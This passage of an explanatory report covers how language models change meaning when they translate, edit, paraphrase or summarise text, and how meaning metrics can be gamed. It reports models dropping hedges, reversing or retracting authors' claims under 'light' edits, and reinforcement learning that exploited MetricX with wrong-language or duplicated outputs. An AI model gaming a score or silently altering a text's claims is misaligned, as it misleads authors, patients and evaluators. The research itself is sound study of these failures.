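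Translators sometimes need to preserve ambiguity. The Latin oracle "Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris" can mean either that a soldier will return and never die in war or that he will never return and will die there, depending on where the reader pauses. Most systems in Zouhar and colleagues' test added commas that produced the favourable reading, while the human translator left them out. Dynamic equivalence also favours keeping the ambiguity, since the original audience was meant to be unsure. An entailment classifier can't represent this ambiguity because it returns one label for each pair of texts, so someone would have to pick a reading first.

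### Small changes in what a text asserts

A lost negation changes the meaning under all three theories, so this row tests only the programs. *ACES* had no category for lost negation. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) describes a later data set that took most of its examples from *ACES* but needed new ones for negation and tense.

Researchers who study negation now tend to avoid the standard scores. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) cites widespread reports that these scores misjudge negation, and uses them only for overall quality. To check negation, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra label the main clause of each translation as affirmative or negated and compared that with the source. Current models mostly preserved negation, though slightly less reliably than they kept affirmative sentences affirmative. That is reassuring about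 translation systems, but the evidence comes from asking an AI judge a narrow question.

*ACES* tests hedges with examples such as a German "könnte" translated as "could" or as "will". Amrhein and colleagues treat "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable, so *ACES* doesn't test the difference between "may" and "can" that made the French leaflet doubtful. Their 2023 averages also combine hedges with idioms, reordered phrases and other mistranslations. The best program was right 87% of the time on this mixed group and BLEU 38%, but a program could do well on it and still miss most of the hedges. Kaliutau's audit of AI judges gives more direct evidence, because the judges often approved a strengthened claim when the sentences around it had also changed.

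### A pattern with exceptions

Automatic scores tend to penalise changes that serve the reader and to miss small changes in what a text asserts. Both faults can arise because most of these scores respond to how much of a text has changed. Adapting a message for a friend changes most of the words, while dropping a hedge changes only one. Two-way entailment has only the first fault, and it rejects the handshake and slogan examples and every French version of the baker example.

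Translators and automatic measures disagree less about reversed meanings than about hedges. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared automatic scores with human annotations and found that they mostly agreed when a translation said the opposite of its source. They agreed less about tone, about which words in a sentence mattered most and about literal translations, which the scores tended to favour. Older challenge sets also show a difference between measures based on word overlap and trained ones. One *ACES* category includes antonyms, such as "I loved every bit of school" for a source that says "hated", along with other tests of world knowledge. BLEU, which measures word overlap, was right on 12% of that category, and the best version of MetricX, a trained measure, was right on 89%. Trained measures have therefore partly overcome the problem for reversed meanings, which are a less subtle change than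 replacing "could" with "will".

### Accuracy against fluency

Professional annotators' penalties combine accuracy errors, where a translation fails to convey the source, with fluency errors, where it reads badly. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain why this affects which automatic measures researchers trust. If the translation systems competing at WMT differ mainly in accuracy, accuracy decides the human ranking, and measures sensitive to accuracy look best. With a different set of systems, fluency could decide the ranking instead.

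They measure the balance as

β = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σ_f²),

where σₐ² is the variance of the systems' accuracy penalties and σ_f² that of their fluency penalties. Suppose four systems have accuracy penalties of 1, 9, 5 and 5 and fluency penalties of 3, 3, 1 and 5. The variances are 8 and 2, so β is 0.8 and accuracy dominates. To give the two equal influence, an evaluator can count the first two systems at 10% each and the last two at 40% each, which makes both variances 3.2 and β 0.5. Shayegh and Kazemi's algorithm finds the weights that reach a chosen β while staying as close to equal as possible.

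Changing the balance between accuracy and fluency sometimes changed which metric ranked first. On Chinese-to-English data from 2023, variants of MetricX and xCOMET overtook one another as β changed, but on English-to-German data from 2024 their order hardly moved. Shayegh and Kazemi advise users to write a few pairs in which one translation is slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, decide which they prefer, and adjust β until the evaluation favours scores that match their preferences.

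No setting of β separates departures from the source that help the reader from those that harm them. A medicines regulator would presumably choose accuracy. But an annotator comparing "a hearty handshake" with the Greek would probably mark an accuracy error too, so the same setting would favour low scores for the handshake. Moving towards fluency would favour higher scores for the handshake, but also for the leaflet that has lost its "not", which still reads well.

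Readers and automatic measures can disagree about translations of novels. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), 15 avid readers compared published English translations of 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions produced by AI agents. The readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages, but MetricX and CometKiwi, both used without a reference translation, and an AI judge given a literary questionnaire all favoured the AI versions.

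Translating a Polish novel, the machine wrote "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". The human translator wrote that the legs "won't do what they're told to", which the reader found far easier to follow. Translating a French novel, the machine kept the Latin phrase "manu militari" where the human wrote "Roughly shoved by a man in uniform". But readers sometimes preferred the machine's more literal wording, such as "bento containers" instead of the human's "plastic containers".

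The readers saw only the English, so their choices can't show that the scores were wrong about which version kept more of the original meaning. The agents also had an advantage with the AI judge, because they had checked and revised their drafts against a modified version of the same questionnaire. That advantage doesn't explain the MetricX and CometKiwi scores.

CometKiwi is a questionable measure of faithfulness in fiction because it may score free but faithful prose too low. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) uses it to measure faithfulness across more than 130,000 paragraphs. If CometKiwi does underrate such prose, some of any trade-off between fluency and faithfulness will come from the metric.

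### Judges that know the purpose

Nord calls a client's instructions about purpose and audience a translation brief. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) argues that a prompt can now give a language model the same information. A prompt can also give this information to an AI judge.

Merx and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge translations made with and without instructions. They gave it the source, the instruction and the translation, without indicating whether the translator had received the instruction. It rated separately how well each translation preserved the meaning and how well it suited its purpose. When the larger models received instructions, their ratings rose on average by 2.6 points out of 100 for meaning and 10.2 for purpose, but their scores on xCOMET, an automatic measure, fell. For conversations and social media posts,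 the judge rated the instructed version higher while xCOMET scored the plain one higher in 21% to 50% of cases.

Native speakers agreed more with the judge than with xCOMET. Their ratings for meaning correlated with the judge's at 0.73 to 0.87, depending on the language, and with xCOMET's at 0.27 to 0.62. Their ratings for purpose correlated with the judge's at 0.54 to 0.82. However, each language had only one annotator. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had also drafted the instructions, which a person then revised, so it was partly judging how well translations followed its own wording. The annotations show that the ratings for meaning and purpose measure different things. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning and 50 for purpose, with the comment "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

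Knowing the purpose helps with the first half of the pattern but may help less with the second, since a judge told that a message is casual and sarcastic has a reason to favor "finalement". For small changes in content, it is more promising to tell the judge what to look for in the particular text, as Zouhar and colleagues do with their rules.

People rated the human translation and six systems on a subset of the examples. Rankings by AI judges that checked the rules agreed with the people's ranking at 0.91, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Judges with a general prompt reached 0.35, and standard scores reached 0.16. CometKiwi gave the human translations a lower average score than any of the 29 systems. The texts were chosen because systems fail on them, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary news. The ranking also has only seven entries.

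The rules changed people's judgments too. Without them, annotators scored the human translations 81 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations 77. After reading the rules, they gave scores of 91 and 68. Some apparent disagreement between people and programs may therefore come from using different criteria.

Someone has to write the rules, however. When Zouhar and colleagues showed the contributors' rules to the translating models, the share of translations that passed rose from 7% to 90%. When the models wrote their own rules before translating, the share reached only 13%. A pharmacist could write rules for the leaflet in a few minutes, because the dose limit and the "may" are obvious places where an error could cause harm. Whoever wrote the rule for the Greek idiom already had to know what the phrase means and which English idiom a translator might wrongly choose.

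## How often do AI systems change meaning when asked only to edit?

Few people give an AI editor any rules beyond a request for light edits. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether that request is enough to preserve meaning. The share of claims or texts that changed ranged from a few percent to 100%. Much of the variation comes from what the user asked for, and much of the rest from what the researchers counted as a change.

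### Student essays and a grammar edit

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that language models significantly alter the meaning of a text even when the user asks only for grammar corrections. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each essay, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five kinds of request: a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completing the essay and expanding it. They used the students' own revisions as a guide to what the students would have done without AI.

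One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku, making a grammar edit, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's comparison. The model kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so an argument for going ahead now appears as a reason to wait. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition, "until we can implement them efficiently".

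The prompt may have caused some of these changes. The expert's comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they conflicted with a request for grammar corrections. The model may have added the condition to follow a comment. But probably no comment asked for the reversal, and for general and minimal edits, the models' emotional vocabulary moved even further from the students' drafts when the researchers left the comments out.

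The study mainly measured how far each revision moved from its first draft, not how often such reversals happen. Abdulhai and colleagues turned each draft into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and drew an arrow from the first draft to the revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were long and mostly pointed the same way, even for minimal edits. The researchers read this as a shift in meaning towards a common position.

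A shift in style would produce the same pattern, because 86 essays rewritten in a model's own formal prose will all move towards that prose, whatever they argue. Abdulhai and colleagues repeated the analysis with other embedding models, which guards against the quirks of one model but not against a sensitivity to style that they all share. In the drug leaflet example, a harmless rewording moved the embedding further than losing a "not" did. The study's main measure is therefore badly suited to detecting its clearest change of meaning, the grammar edit that reversed the original point, because the model mostly swapped the places of "perks" and "cons" and used synonyms for them.

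Other results don't depend on embeddings, but most of them also concern style:

- **Vocabulary.** The researchers compared how often each word occurred before and after revision, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Students scored mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least, averaged 0.48 for general revisions, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.
- **Grammar.** Even when the request was for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives.
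- **Emotional words.** In general revisions, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. Students' own revisions usually changed each category by less than 5%.

The figures for pronouns and adjectives are good evidence that the models changed more than the "minimal" edit they were asked for. An author who asked for a light edit and lost a third of the pronouns has reason to object even if the argument is intact. However, none of these figures measures how many claims changed. The examples show that a grammar edit can reverse a claim, but they were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often this happens.

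Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 American participants write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot running GPT-4o mini to use as they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27, the heavy users, had it generate much of their text. GPT-4o then labelled the position each essay took. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people assigned to write without AI. This is a relative increase, like a hypothetical rise from 30% to 51%.

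Participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but they chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money might be more likely both to let the chatbot do the writing and to submit a neutral essay. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any effect. The trial also has no earlier drafts to show whether the chatbot changed anyone's position. Its most direct evidence is the participants' ratings of their own essays. Heavy users rated theirs as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the result.

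### Counting claims

The essay study does not count altered claims, but Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do so for scientific prose in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. They gave models 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, along with various requests. DeepSeek V4 Flash then listed every claim in each original paragraph and judged whether the revision had kept, strengthened, weakened, narrowed, retracted or dropped it.

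When asked only to polish the paragraph, the models weakened or narrowed between 3% and 11% of the claims. When asked to make it survive peer review, they usually weakened or narrowed between 14% and 33%. The gap between the two requests was wider for retractions, where the model wrote that a claim doesn't hold or hasn't been shown. The table compares one round of polishing with one round in which the model wrote a critical review of the paragraph before revising it. The right-hand columns count sentences that question or restrict a claim without any support in the original.

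| Model | Claims retracted, polishing | Claims retracted, after review | Unsupported doubts per 100 words, polishing | Unsupported doubts per 100 words, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 18.3% | 0.07 | 1.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 25.3% | 0.04 | 1.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.03 | 0.54 |

GPT-6 Astra retracted claims just as often when Liao and colleagues asked it to make a paragraph scientifically accurate as when the request mentioned reviewers. An author might think of that request as a light edit, but it can reasonably be read as permission to correct the science.

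Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers and found that its retractions mostly fixed overstated claims or explanations, while most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. A test of preserved meaning would rightly reject both kinds of change, because an editor who fixes an exaggeration has changed what the author said, and the author should know about it.

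The figures for polishing deserve some caution because they leave out claims that the models strengthened and depend on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did badly in Kaliutau's audit until it had a checklist. Liao and colleagues gave it a similarly specific task, and in a validation test it caught 97% of the unsupported doubts they had planted. Two other models that tracked the claims agreed that GPT-6 Astra retracted the most, but agreed less about which claims it had retracted.

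A request to polish text can ask for more than tidying. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test in which models had to make a cautious paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions overstated the findings by adding unsupported numbers or promotional comparisons, or by removing hedges. GPT-4o mini added 54 superlatives. The paragraphs were invented for the test, and the scoring counted words, so a single "dramatically" could be enough to fail a revision. The word "compelling" probably explains part of the difference from Liao and colleagues' results, but *Paper Pilot* also tested older models.

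*Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* compares copyediting by a version of ChatGPT, Grammarly and a human editor. About a quarter of ChatGPT's readability edits made no difference to the quality of the text, and 14% made it harder to read. The article also describes an earlier comparison in which ChatGPT-4 corrected 86 of the 171 errors that a human editor had found. These results don't count changes in meaning, but an editor that makes many needless changes has more chances to alter the meaning.

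### Paraphrase and lost hedges

Paraphrasing replaces much of the wording that polishing leaves alone, including hedges. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures certainty distortion, the share of texts whose expressed certainty changes after a rewrite. In one example, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report to say that the disease was the cause.

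They used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from chest X-ray reports, half of which they had selected for containing a hedge or similar marker. GPT-5.4 mini compared each original with its rewrite, without being told which was which, and rated which was more certain on a five-point scale. It compared each pair in both orders, and contradictory answers counted as no difference. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that were more or less certain than the original.

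| Model | Scientific finding, paraphrased | Scientific finding, as newspaper report | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

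Most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama. Both strengthened and weakened scientific findings about equally often, but GPT-5.4 nano strengthened X-ray sentences three times as often as it weakened them, while Llama usually weakened them. Newspaper style made this worse because Claude and Gemini adopted phrases such as "Scientists have discovered". Journalists also use such phrases, but the published news versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in only 23.9% of cases. Belem and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison, since journalists had other information and other aims.

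The X-ray sentences changed less even though the medical sources contain about three times as many markers of uncertainty per word. Belem and colleagues suggest that models fall back on familiar wording for general scientific claims because their training data contains many of them, but has no information about a particular patient. They also tested whether models strengthen claims they believe and weaken those they doubt, and found no meaningful relation.

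The overall rates of change are less certain than the direction of change. Any perceived difference counts, however slight, and people agree little about these differences. Krippendorff's alpha among 129 annotators was about 0.25, far below the customary minimum. GPT-5.4 mini's judgments correlated with the average human opinion at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator, so it is a fair substitute for a human annotator, though human annotators are themselves unreliable here. A more sensitive judge would have found more changes and a less sensitive one fewer. But random mistakes would fall equally in both directions, so they can't explain why most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

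Belem and colleagues treat certainty as separate from meaning, so they count "there is evidence to suggest that X may cause Y" and "we conclude that X causes Y" as having the same semantic meaning. A provider could use this distinction to argue that dropping a hedge leaves the "semantics" of the input intact under the AI Act and so requires no mark, though a doctor reading the paraphrased X-ray report would not accept that argument.

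### Simplifying and summarising medical notes

In medical notes, "possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan and "pneumonia" to treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 hospital documents and marked 9,184 findings with one of five levels of certainty: definitely absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and something to check. Three models either rewrote each document in plain language for patients, with instructions to preserve its meaning, or summarised it for another clinician. A second version of each prompt also told the model to add no diagnoses and to keep uncertain statements uncertain.

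| Request | Findings that survived | Survivors with the same level | Survivors that became definite statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient version | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, guarded | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |
| Summary | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, guarded | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |

The patient versions lost more findings than the summaries did, although only the summaries were meant to be short. Few of the surviving findings, about 1% to 2%, became more cautious. BERTScore stayed around 82% in every condition, so it did not reveal the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 78% of the levels correctly when Du and colleagues asked it to do only that, so recognising them was not the main obstacle.

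Claude Haiku 4.5 had very different results in the two medical studies. Belem and colleagues found that it changed the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences it simplified, while Du and colleagues found that it failed to keep the level of certainty for 66% of the findings that remained in its patient versions. The main reason for the difference is probably that Du and colleagues counted only findings that came with a marker of uncertainty or absence, in documents chosen for having several kinds of marker. When Belem and colleagues extended their test to whole X-ray reports and counted every sentence, the rate fell to between 2% and 5%. For the abstracts of academic papers, it was 15% to 25% of the claims.

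The first way of counting suits a doctor who wants to know whether a "possible" in the output can be trusted, or whether a definite statement was originally hedged. But Du and colleagues' method also inflates the losses somewhat. They searched the output for the same term, a variant of it or an equivalent in a medical dictionary, so a finding explained in plain words could count as missing. Over a third of the marked findings were definite absences, such as "no pneumonia", which contain no hedge that could be lost. Two of the researchers checked 891 findings by hand and found that 82% of the automatic markings were correct.

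Ansari (2026), in *The Slop Paradox*, also reports that models eroded the hedging in 450 chest X-ray reports when they summarised them, standardised them or turned them into teaching cases. Kaliutau cites *Epistemic erosion* (Nnamdi et al., 2026) as evidence that summaries and rewrites shift certainty in legal, clinical and scientific text. The subtitle of *Epistemic erosion* calls this "an error class beyond hallucination", because certainty can shift without the model inventing anything.

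### Translations that could harm a patient

Studies of medical translation often classify errors by their consequences. According to the review *Beyond translation*, a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions. For Spanish and Chinese, more than 90% of sentences had no error that could affect the patient's understanding or the clinical instructions. For Russian, the share was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

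A high accuracy rate per sentence can still leave most documents with an error. If 90% of sentences were accurate and errors fell at random, only 12% of 20-sentence instruction sheets would be error-free (0.9²⁰). The much lower rate of harmful errors suggests that most mistakes would confuse patients without endangering them.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* covers Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful translations, while Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful output in two categories of instruction. Most of the differences between the tools were not statistically significant, so the test is weak evidence that ChatGPT-4 is safe, and even weaker evidence that it is safer than the other two. Translators reviewing the output found mistranslated medical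 terms and abbreviations from all three tools.

The language matters at least as much as the tool. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate matched professional translators for Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole. Machine translation may therefore be least reliable for the patients who have the fewest human translators available.

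Those error rates would be alarming for a professional translation service, but *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* notes that most emergency patients who prefer another language still receive their instructions in English. For a Russian speaker who can't read English, a Russian sheet with a 6% chance of a harmful error may well be safer than an English one. A hospital would need to compare the two, because error counts alone can't show which is safer.

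### Better instructions and newer models

Telling a model to preserve certainty helps only partly. Belem and colleagues added three instructions in turn to their scientific tasks: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty. Together these lowered the average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for newspaper versions. Only the last instruction removed the overall tendency to strengthen claims, and it did so by balancing claims made too strong with claims made too weak. This helps someone studying many rewrites, but any single rewrite may still be wrong in either direction.

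The guarded prompts in the hospital study raised the share of findings that kept their level by 7 to 19 percentage points, and they worked better for summaries than for patient versions. Under the strict rules in *Paper Pilot*, the two models still removed hedges 29 and 11 times. Kaliutau told the model that wrote the rewrites to keep every proposition and qualification, yet most of the rewrites he had reviewed may contain unplanned changes. In Belem and colleagues' test, distortion increased when the model always chose its most probable next word, mostly because it strengthened more claims.

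They also used the newspaper task to compare small models with larger ones from the same companies. The last column below is the difference between the previous two.

| Model | Certainty changed (%) | Claim stronger (%) | Claim weaker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
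| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

Larger Claude models did clearly better than smaller ones, and larger Gemini models did slightly better. GPT-5.4 changed about as many claims as the smallest GPT model, but it weakened twice as many as it strengthened. This fits Liao and colleagues' finding that later GPT versions soften claims more than earlier ones when revising for peer review. A checker that looked only for exaggeration would miss most of GPT-5.4's changes. On X-ray paraphrases, where GPT-5.4 mostly strengthened claims, size made no consistent difference.

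Liao and colleagues tested the most recent models in these studies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did well when asked only to polish. That result may not carry over to hospital notes. Du and colleagues tested three models from 2025, GPT-oss-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a current leading model might keep many more of the hedges. But a company that rewrites millions of notes has good reason to choose a small, cheap model, and small models produced most of the high rates of meaning change in these studies.

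## How can a meaning test be gamed?

A company whose small model keeps dropping hedges could train it to do better on a meaning test. Even if nobody means to cheat, training reinforces whatever raises the score, so if some bad outputs score well, the model will probably start to produce them.

### Training against a translation metric

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Mending the Holes*, while trying to improve translation into languages with few human translations to learn from. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model translates a sentence several times (here, eight), a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. They had no reference translations, so they took the score, or reward, from MetricX-24, which works without them. They reversed the sign of its scores, so the scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

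One example is an English sentence about two American sports bodies that want to make gymnastics safe. The model should have translated it into Chinese.

| Output | MetricX-24 score |
|---|---|
| A Chinese translation, then the same translation again | −2.91 |
| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes being free to concentrate on training | −2.05 |

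All four scores are close to perfect, and the version with the invented clause has the highest. xCOMET gave the Korean version 97.9 out of 100.

Liu and colleagues trained one fairly small open multilingual model, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, on language pairs it already translated badly. With MetricX as the only reward, the share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. The repeated translations came from an even smaller model in a pilot experiment. It repeated itself every time, while the larger models never did.

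Repeating the translation worked because MetricX receives all its texts joined together, including the reference if there is one. The second copy sits where a reference would be, so the metric in effect compares the translation with itself. Output in the wrong language wasn't penalized because MetricX's input didn't specify which language the user wanted, and a multilingual metric treats a sentence and its translation into any language as similar. MetricX was also trained on ratings of real attempts at translation, so its training data probably included few outputs as odd as these.

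Liu and colleagues repaired the reward with two additions. If a language detector finds that the output is in the wrong language, the reward is −25. Otherwise it is

reward = MetricX score + 20 × F1,

where F1 measures how well the words of the two texts match. A program uses embeddings to pair words in the source with words in the translation. Precision falls when the model adds words that have no partner, and recall falls when it leaves out words from the source.

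With both additions, the wrong-language rate was 4.44% and the average translation length came close to that of the human references. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the repaired model in 42% of cases and the untrained one in about 24%. For English to Kannada, they preferred the repaired model in 51% of cases and the untrained one in about 10%.

The scores were a poor guide to how much weight to give word matching. As Liu and colleagues raised that weight from 0 to 20, BLEU improved from 12.9 to 19.7, but MetricX and xCOMET got slightly worse. A developer relying on those two trained metrics would have given word matching little or no weight. Liu and colleagues relied on BLEU instead, partly because the training had been pushing the model towards high scores on trained metrics.

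The repair closes the gaps that the researchers noticed. If the drug leaflet loses its "not", 17 of the 18 source words still have matches, so F1 is 0.97 and the reward drops by about 0.6 on a scale 45 points wide. Korean in place of Chinese is easy to spot, but a model that learned to state hedged claims more firmly would produce normal-looking text, and AI judges already approve many strengthened claims even without such training.

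### Choosing data and outputs with a score

A developer can distort a score without training on it directly. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases where the metric that evaluates a system, or a related one, has already influenced the system's output.

In one experiment, researchers trained copies of a small model on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked the examples at random for one copy and used the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, MetricX or xCOMET for the others. For English to Chinese, each metric gave its best score to the copy trained on the examples it had selected. Most of the other scores were also higher than with random selection, so the filtering probably helped, but the scores could not show which filter was best.

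The distortion was stronger when the outputs were selected with a metric. Pombal and colleagues had a translation model write 20 versions of each passage, then used a metric to keep the version that agreed best with the others. The table gives average scores for English-to-Chinese translation. BLEURT is another metric trained on human ratings.

| How the system chose its output | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
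|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable words, no metric | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 |
| Chosen with COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 |
| Chosen with BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 |

When one metric was used to choose the outputs, its own score rose and the scores on the other two metrics fell. On passages where the chrF score stayed the same, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score by almost 2 points. If COMET had not also been used to choose the outputs, a gain of that size would mean people preferred the new system about 95% of the time.

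Evaluating with a different metric often fails to prevent gaming, because trained metrics learn from similar ratings and have similar designs. Choosing outputs with BLEURT also raised COMET scores relative to chrF, though by less than choosing with COMET did. AI judges have the same weakness. When Prometheus 2, a judge model, picked the outputs for Chinese to English, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET and chrF both fell. In the 2024 WMT competition, a system that chose outputs with COMET came first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in every pair.

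Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use the interfering metric, and score them with that metric and with several others.
2. Train a statistical model to predict the interfering metric's score from the other scores.
3. For the system under suspicion, replace the interfering metric's scores with these predictions.

The gains were small. On a measure of agreement with people about which system is better, where 1 is perfect, the corrected and uncorrected scores were both 0.828. Among the strongest systems, the correction raised agreement from 0.678 to 0.685. One choice of inputs reached 0.866 across all systems, but Pombal and colleagues found it by comparing results on the same test data, so it may do less well elsewhere. The method also requires the evaluator to know which metric the developer used. Even a perfect correction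 would only recover the score COMET would normally have given, so it would not help with errors that COMET normally misses.

An editing tool that keeps rewriting until a checker approves also selects its outputs by score. Suppose every rewrite of a leaflet drops the hedge, and the checker wrongly approves one in 20. If the verdicts were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts would pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). They wouldn't be fully independent, because the model tends to repeat its mistake and the checker tends to catch it each time. But the risk for a tool that retries would still be higher than the checker's error rate on single texts.

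### How small steps add up

A rewrite can also move far from its source through steps that are each small enough to pass. Suppose a checker approves any edit whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the previous version. Each edit can then turn the embedding by up to 18.2 degrees, the angle whose cosine is 0.95. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) shows that the angle between the first and last versions can't exceed the sum of the angles between successive versions. Five approved edits can therefore turn the embedding by up to 91 degrees, where the similarity is about zero.

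That limit assumes that every edit turns the embedding in the same direction, as might happen if each one made the text a little more promotional. If each edit turned it in a random new direction, the similarity would shrink on average by a factor of 0.95 with each edit.

| Approved edits | Similarity to the original, all in one direction | Similarity to the original, random directions |
|---|---|---|
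| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.77 |

Many embedding models give even unrelated texts a similarity well above zero, so real edits are unlikely to reach the bottom of the middle column.

Comparing each version with the original would stop both series at the second edit. It would also block many heavy revisions that authors make on purpose, and it requires someone to have kept the original. It still wouldn't catch changes that hardly affect the score. The rough calculation for averaged word embeddings gives the leaflet without "not" a similarity of 0.97 to its source, so the leaflet would pass either check.

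Strict two-way entailment prevents meaning from drifting over a chain of rewrites, because if each version is equivalent to the one before, the last is equivalent to the first. In practice, though, classifiers and AI judges tolerate small differences at each step, which can add up. One-way entailment also holds from the first text to the last, but it allows each summary to leave out more than the one before, so a long series of faithful summaries can end with almost nothing.

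### What happens when models rewrite their own rewrites

Real chains of AI rewrites usually drift less than the worst case allows. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase opening sentences from book chapters, film scripts and news stories 50 times, each time working only from the previous version. When a model always picked its most probable next word, it soon fell into a loop. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With some randomness in word choice, GPT-4o mini produced 24 to 31 different sentences on average in 50 rounds, and about two-thirds of its chains were still producing new ones after 450 rounds. These counts track changes in wording, so they don't show how far the meaning moved.

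Belem and colleagues measured one part of meaning, certainty, by comparing each of five successive paraphrases with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round, but X-ray sentences kept changing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. If each round had strengthened a fifth of the remaining sentences, the total would have reached 67%. The share of sentences made less certain hardly grew, so the errors didn't cancel out.

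Repeated translation can badly distort a text when the model is weak in one of the languages. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. When Llama 3.1 8B translated it through Thai, the story had changed by the tenth round to one about a bus being fined $50,000. By the fiftieth round the bus was receiving compensation, and by the hundredth a small car was receiving it instead. The models kept the facts much better when translating through French, German or Dutch. Stricter instructions helped, as did making the model's word choice less random. Newer systems would probably handle Thai far better, but each is weaker in some languages.

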